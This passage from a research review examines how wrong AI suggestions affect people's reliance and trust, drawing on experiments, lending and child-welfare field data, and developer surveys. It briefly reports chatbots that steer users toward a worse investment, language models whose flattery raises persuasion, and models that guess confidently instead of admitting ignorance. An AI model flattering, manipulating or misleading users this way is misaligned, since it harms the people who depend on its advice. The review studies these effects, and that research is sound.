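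Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. This made them slightly more careful. In the fourth experiment, participants with these payments consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. But they still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people who faced the same payments without AI. If these are shares of all six questions, people with AI lost an average of 36 cents, while those without it lost 3 cents.

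These experiments show how much harm unnoticed bad suggestions can do, but not how they affect later trust. Every group with AI received mostly wrong advice, so no group used an AI with a good record for comparison. The researchers do not describe giving feedback between questions. Participants asked for help on most questions, but the published averages don't show whether they asked less often as the session went on.

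Feedback may not be enough to keep people from following wrong answers if the AI is only sometimes wrong. Shaw and Nave, in *Tri-System Theory of Cognition*, gave people an optional AI assistant that was secretly faulty on some reasoning problems. In one experiment, those who consulted it followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. In another, half of the 450 participants received immediate feedback and a 20-cent bonus for right answers, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Shaw and Nave report that wrong AI answers reduced accuracy even with the bonus and feedback.

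This is compatible with the finding that feedback reduces reliance on a consistently bad adviser. People can learn from feedback how often to trust an AI that is sometimes right, but not which of its next answers will be wrong. The experiment also combined feedback with money, so it can't separate their effects.

People can sometimes find out whether a chatbot's answer is right by checking it elsewhere, but trust may make them less likely to discover a mistake. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, those who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right answer when it had given them a wrong one.

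### Telling people how accurate an adviser is

A company could tell users how accurate its AI is instead of leaving them to find out from experience. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television game show. Three contestants claimed to be the same person, and only one was telling the truth. The 545 participants read five transcripts, guessed who was genuine, and then saw an AI's guesses, which they could adopt instead of their own.

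Depending on the group, the AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts. The researchers told half of the groups the AI's score before they decided whether to switch. Nobody learned which guesses were right. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's guess as a share of all transcripts, including those where they already agreed with it and so could not switch.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, score hidden | Switched, score disclosed | Final accuracy, score hidden | Final accuracy, score disclosed |
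|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

When the score was hidden, people switched to the AI's guess about equally often whichever AI they had. They also expected each AI to be right about 60% of the time, even after seeing all its guesses. Showing the score made people switch less often to the guesses of the two weaker AIs, but made little difference for the AI that was as accurate as people expected.

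Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosing an AI's accuracy score prevents a poor AI from making people worse at detecting lies. With the worst AI, people's accuracy fell by 5 percentage points after they saw its guesses if the score was hidden, and did not fall if the score was disclosed. However, both groups finished with nearly the same accuracy (26% and 25%), because the group with disclosure had started lower, before anyone had learned anything about the AI. The results for the AI with 40% accuracy are better evidence of a benefit, since people who knew its score finished 6 percentage points ahead of those who didn't, a significant difference.

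The disclosure was also more useful than a real label could be, because it gave the AI's exact score on the five transcripts the participant saw. A published accuracy figure usually describes performance on other people's questions and may not apply to the user's own.

Disclosing an adviser's motive may affect people's reliance on it less than disclosing its accuracy. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased good choices by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Knowing why an adviser might mislead them doesn't show people how often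 it is wrong, as an accuracy score would.

### AI that sometimes withholds advice

An AI could also help users by staying silent when it is likely to be wrong. This would remove some bad suggestions, but it might also change how people treat the remaining advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this second effect in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, each with two good options and several poor ones. When the AI gave advice, it always recommended a good option, and participants received no feedback.

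In one group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers had told participants that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, but they chose at random when to withhold it. The other group received advice on every decision. On the last two decisions, the AI gave both groups sound advice as the test suggestion.

The 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest accepted the final advice 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes been silent and 38% if it had not. Everyone else accepted it slightly, but not significantly, less often after the silences (68% compared with 73%). The effect of the silences differed significantly between the two groups, which suggests that an average across all users would hide how silence affects reliance.

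Among self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in reliance. When their first answers were poor, experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, although the fall was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Acceptance in the abstention group rose from 61% to 67%. All the advice was sound, so reliance can fall even without bad suggestions.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgement. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent, but the researchers estimate that this reduction accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. They found no sign that silence made these participants more confident in the AI's recommendations.

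Another explanation is that the AI that always spoke annoyed people more. On the two decisions where the other AI stayed silent, this one recommended a different good option even to people who had already chosen well. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but they could test this on only about half of the 115 self-rated experts.

The silences were unrelated to the AI's accuracy, yet they affected how readily people accepted its advice. Users could therefore respond in the same way to an AI that goes silent at random and to one that goes silent when it is likely to be wrong. Abstention can help users rely on the right suggestions only if the AI predicts its own errors better than chance.

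### Judging an adviser by its reasons

For some questions, feedback can't reveal a correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* examined how people choose an adviser for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for their children. The 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read advice from three chatbots on each of eight dilemmas. One chatbot recommended the option that fitted the participant's values and gave reasons that matched those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared about less. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

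When participants chose which chatbot they would rather ask, they most often picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite option (40% of choices). That was 10 percentage points more than for the chatbot that matched only their decision and 8 points more than for the one that matched both. People may find such an adviser useful because it raises an argument they hadn't considered. If so, experimenters who count every recommendation that people disagree with as a bad suggestion would misjudge how people see the adviser.

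The preference weakened when participants imagined giving the chatbots new tasks, and shifted towards the chatbot that matched both their values and their decision. The share who wanted none of the chatbots rose from 12% for asking advice to 38% for letting a chatbot act on their behalf. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers inferred from the questionnaire which option each person favoured.

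Shared reasons are also a poor guide to accuracy, because a chatbot can appeal to someone's values while giving bad advice. Social warmth can also mislead. Jones and colleagues found that the odds of persuading a participant were about 2.5 times as high if the language model's first message contained flattery. They didn't assign flattery at random, so some of this link may come from models flattering people who were already easier to persuade.

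## Workplace records and surveys of people who use AI suggestions

In an experiment, researchers choose when an adviser makes a mistake and what it suggests next. At work, the suggestions and the circumstances change together, so people may have many reasons for accepting fewer suggestions after a bad one. To isolate the effect of the bad suggestion, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after it and know that the later suggestions were comparable to the earlier ones.

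Field studies rarely meet both conditions. The study that comes closest followed private lenders, who relied slightly less on an automated adviser after more of its choices had gone wrong. Studies of employees and drivers show that people reject suggestions that look poor to them, as players did in the puzzle games, but these studies don't show whether people have lost trust in the source.

### Lenders who could switch their adviser off

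Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, studied a Chinese peer-to-peer lending website, where individuals lend money to strangers and bear the loss if a borrower defaults. In April 2015 the company introduced a free robo-adviser, a program that chose loans to suit each lender's budget and risk tolerance and invested in them. Lenders could switch it off at any time and choose loans themselves.

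The researchers had complete records for a random sample of lenders. For 2,101 of them, they compared the share of loans the robo-adviser chose each month with the number of its loans that had defaulted the month before. They measured each lender against that lender's own average, so differences between keen and reluctant users don't explain the result.

When more of the robo-adviser's loans defaulted, lenders gave it a smaller share of their loans the next month. The estimated relationship is

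change in share = −0.014 × ln(new number of defaults / old number of defaults)

If defaults double, the share of loans a lender makes with the robo-adviser falls by 0.014 × 0.69, or about one percentage point, for example from 42% to 41%. Ten times as many defaults would lower the share by only about three points. Ge and colleagues write that a 1% increase in defaults lowers the share by 1.4%, which overstates their own estimate about a hundredfold.

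Defaults from two months earlier had no significant effect. This fits the quick recoveries in some of the experiments, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the older defaults mattered as much as the recent ones.

When more of the loans they had picked themselves defaulted, lenders used the robo-adviser more the next month. This effect was at least as large as their reaction to the program's failures (a coefficient of 0.026), so they don't seem to have judged the program more harshly than themselves, unlike many participants in the betting studies by Dietvorst and colleagues.

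Bad experiences from before the robo-adviser existed had the opposite effect. Lenders who had suffered more defaults were less likely to try it when it arrived. The estimates imply that lenders with twice as many defaults had about 29% lower odds of trying it in the first month. Ge and colleagues suggest that these lenders had come to see the whole website as risky. If so, people can avoid an adviser because of losses it did not cause.

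A default is an imperfect sign of a bad suggestion, because a sensible loan can fail if the borrower unexpectedly loses a job. *Missing Pieces* (2024), which tracked 51 gig drivers' trust over time, concerns the same difficulty, that following a recommendation can have results ranging from good to bad when outcomes are uncertain. The number of defaults also depends on how many loans the robo-adviser has chosen. The rate of return on its loans, which depends less on their number, had no significant effect on later use.

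Ge and colleagues found that the more lenders changed their use of the robo-adviser, the lower their returns were, and concluded that lenders reacted too much to recent results. But in the same analysis, lenders who used it for a larger share of their loans also earned less, so leaving it switched on might not have improved their returns.

### Wrong risk scores in a child welfare office

In the lending study, researchers had to infer a suggestion's quality from its result. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a more direct measure. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answered calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decided which families to investigate. From August 2016, a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. A technical fault turned some of the facts about a family into zeros, which led the program to display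 wrong scores. The researchers later calculated what those scores should have been.

Staff often made the right correction. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. They needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate a family in the highest-risk group, but they still investigated only 57% of the families wrongly placed in that group, compared with 66% of the group as a whole. Staff could hear the caller and look up the county's records, so they had information that the faulty score left out.

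Staff who ignored the scores and judged each family on the facts might have made similar choices. But the staff do seem to have paid some attention to the program. After it was introduced, the share of the highest-risk families (by the corrected score) that they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, and the rise persisted in data up to December 2017. However, they investigated these families about equally often whatever score the program displayed, so it isn't clear how much of the rise the scores caused.

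The lasting rise doesn't suggest that wrong scores drove staff away from the program, but staff may not have known the scores were wrong. The program didn't show the facts behind a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have discovered the fault if it had. Staff could also disagree with a score without thinking less of the program, because they had to consider things it didn't measure, such as whether the county had recently investigated the family.

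The fault could have provided a good test of later trust, because some staff must have seen more wrong scores than others, partly by chance. A researcher could compare how staff who saw more wrong scores and staff who saw fewer treated correct scores afterwards, but De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed all the staff together. The same comparison would work for doctors who receive automated alerts or programmers who receive code suggestions, if the software recorded what each person saw and someone later determined which alerts or suggestions were wrong.

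### Why rejected suggestions are hard to interpret

Workers follow suggestions selectively. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* reports that drivers on a large platform were less likely to go where an algorithm suggested if the suggestion conflicted with their own experience of that place and time, or with what other drivers were doing. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, but the finding concerns drivers' experience of the place, not of the algorithm's earlier mistakes. A driver who rejects one unpromising location may still trust the next suggestion.

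*i-Rebalance* (2024) surveyed 99 drivers for the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi about whether they would accept a suggestion to move to a particular area. Drivers refused more often when the area ranked lower among their predicted preferences, and less often when the expected income was higher. If a driver follows a bad suggestion on a quiet afternoon, and the next few suggestions are also unattractive because there are few passengers anywhere, the driver will refuse more of them even if their trust in the program hasn't changed.

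People also reject advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. In a field experiment in Japan, workers who stocked drinks machines were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to sell, mainly, they said, because of the extra work. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment on an online labour platform in which workers held back from using AI advice because of how it would make them look. That experiment also included a notice about the AI's recommendations, meant to stop workers from losing trust after an isolated error. An employer who saw only the refusals might wrongly conclude that the advice was bad or that workers distrusted it.

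The other obstacle is that people seldom find out what would have happened if they had followed a suggestion they rejected. Suppose a driver receives 100 suggestions, follows 60 and finds passengers quickly on 45 of those trips. The suggestions appear to be 75% accurate, but the true figure could be anywhere from 45%, if all 40 rejected suggestions would have failed, to 85%, if all would have succeeded. Neither the driver nor a researcher with the driver's records can tell where in that range it falls, and a driver who stops looking at suggestions learns even less.

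The child welfare records have the same gap. Nobody visited the families that staff decided not to investigate, so the records can't show how many of those decisions were mistakes. Among the families that staff did investigate with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county later offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low and to 15% of the others. This suggests that staff were right to override the low scores.

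### Developers' trust and use

Surveys ask people directly about trust, so researchers don't have to infer it from refusals. The largest recent ones cover software developers, who use AI heavily and can often test its suggestions by running the code. In the *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, 14,304 people said when they trusted AI output at work. Nearly half (48%) trusted it when they could easily verify it, 12% did not trust it for most tasks, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. Most of the rest trusted it only for low-risk tasks, or for many tasks but not for important decisions.

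Stack Overflow counts everyone except the 12% and the few who were unsure as having some trust, and reports that trust rose from 31% to 87% in a year. These figures aren't comparable, because in 2025 Stack Overflow asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output, while its new survey included the option of trusting the output when they could check it. Someone who expects frequent mistakes and checks everything could choose that option.

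The earlier surveys allow a better comparison. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the figures for use and favourable views in 2024 and 2025, and its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives those for trust.

| Survey | Use AI tools | View AI tools favourably | Trust AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | – | 62% | Different question |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 29% |
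| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 40% |

In a survey of developers, use of AI tools rose by 17 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, while trust in them fell by 11. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* gives slightly higher trust figures for the same survey, with a fall of 10 points, from 43% to 33%.

Part of the fall may be due to Stack Overflow adding a neutral answer in 2025. Among people learning to program, the share with some or high trust in AI's accuracy fell from 49% to 37%, but the share with high trust rose from 4% to 6%. We might expect this if many people who had previously ticked "somewhat" moved to the neutral answer.

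People can use AI tools regularly and still distrust the output. In Solidity's 2025 survey of 1,095 developers who program in its language for writing blockchain contracts, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output. If both figures cover everyone who responded, at least 33% did both.

It can be sensible to keep using an AI after trusting it less. Suppose a programmer needs 20 minutes to write a piece of code, or 5 minutes to get a version from an AI and check it. If the check fails, the programmer writes the code by hand. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the average is 5 + 0.2 × 20, or 9 minutes. If the programmer's estimate of its accuracy falls to 60%, the expected average rises to 13 minutes, still much less than 20. The AI is worth trying as long as it is right more than 25% of the time and the check reliably catches its mistakes.

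Developers seem to use AI mostly where they can check it. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), developers who build software with AI mainly use it to write code in areas they know (67%) and to find bugs (61%), and much less to run or repair systems customers depend on (20%). Among those who use AI coding assistants or agents, 73% do so daily.

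These surveys can't show that bad suggestions caused trust to fall. Waters (2026) reports that 66% of developers in the 2025 survey complained of answers that were "almost right, but not quite", but the survey didn't record whether they had trusted AI more before receiving such answers. The published percentages don't follow the same people from year to year. People who took up AI recently may have been more sceptical from the start, and the AI systems themselves changed between surveys. Waters also notes that Stack Overflow recruited respondents mainly through its own channels, so its most active users were more likely to take part.

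### How often current models guess wrongly

The effect of bad suggestions matters in practice because even leading AI models sometimes guess wrongly when they could admit that they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guesses at, out of those it can't answer correctly.

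In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of guessing when it couldn't answer correctly, at 1%. The next lowest rates were 12% and 13%, and every other model that Artificial Analysis ranked guessed at least 13% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, one of those other models, had the highest accuracy on the test, at 67%. It must therefore have guessed wrongly on at least 13% of the remaining 33%, or about 4 in every 100 questions.

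The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong, out of those it either gets wrong or declines to answer. This differs from the share of its answers that are wrong. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 13% means it gives about 5 wrong answers to the other 40, so about 8% of the answers it gives are wrong. A rate of 50% means it gives 20 wrong answers, or 25% of its answers. A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it declines to answer most questions.

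Models differ in how often their confident answers are right, so someone who has learned from one model that a confident answer is usually right could be misled by another.
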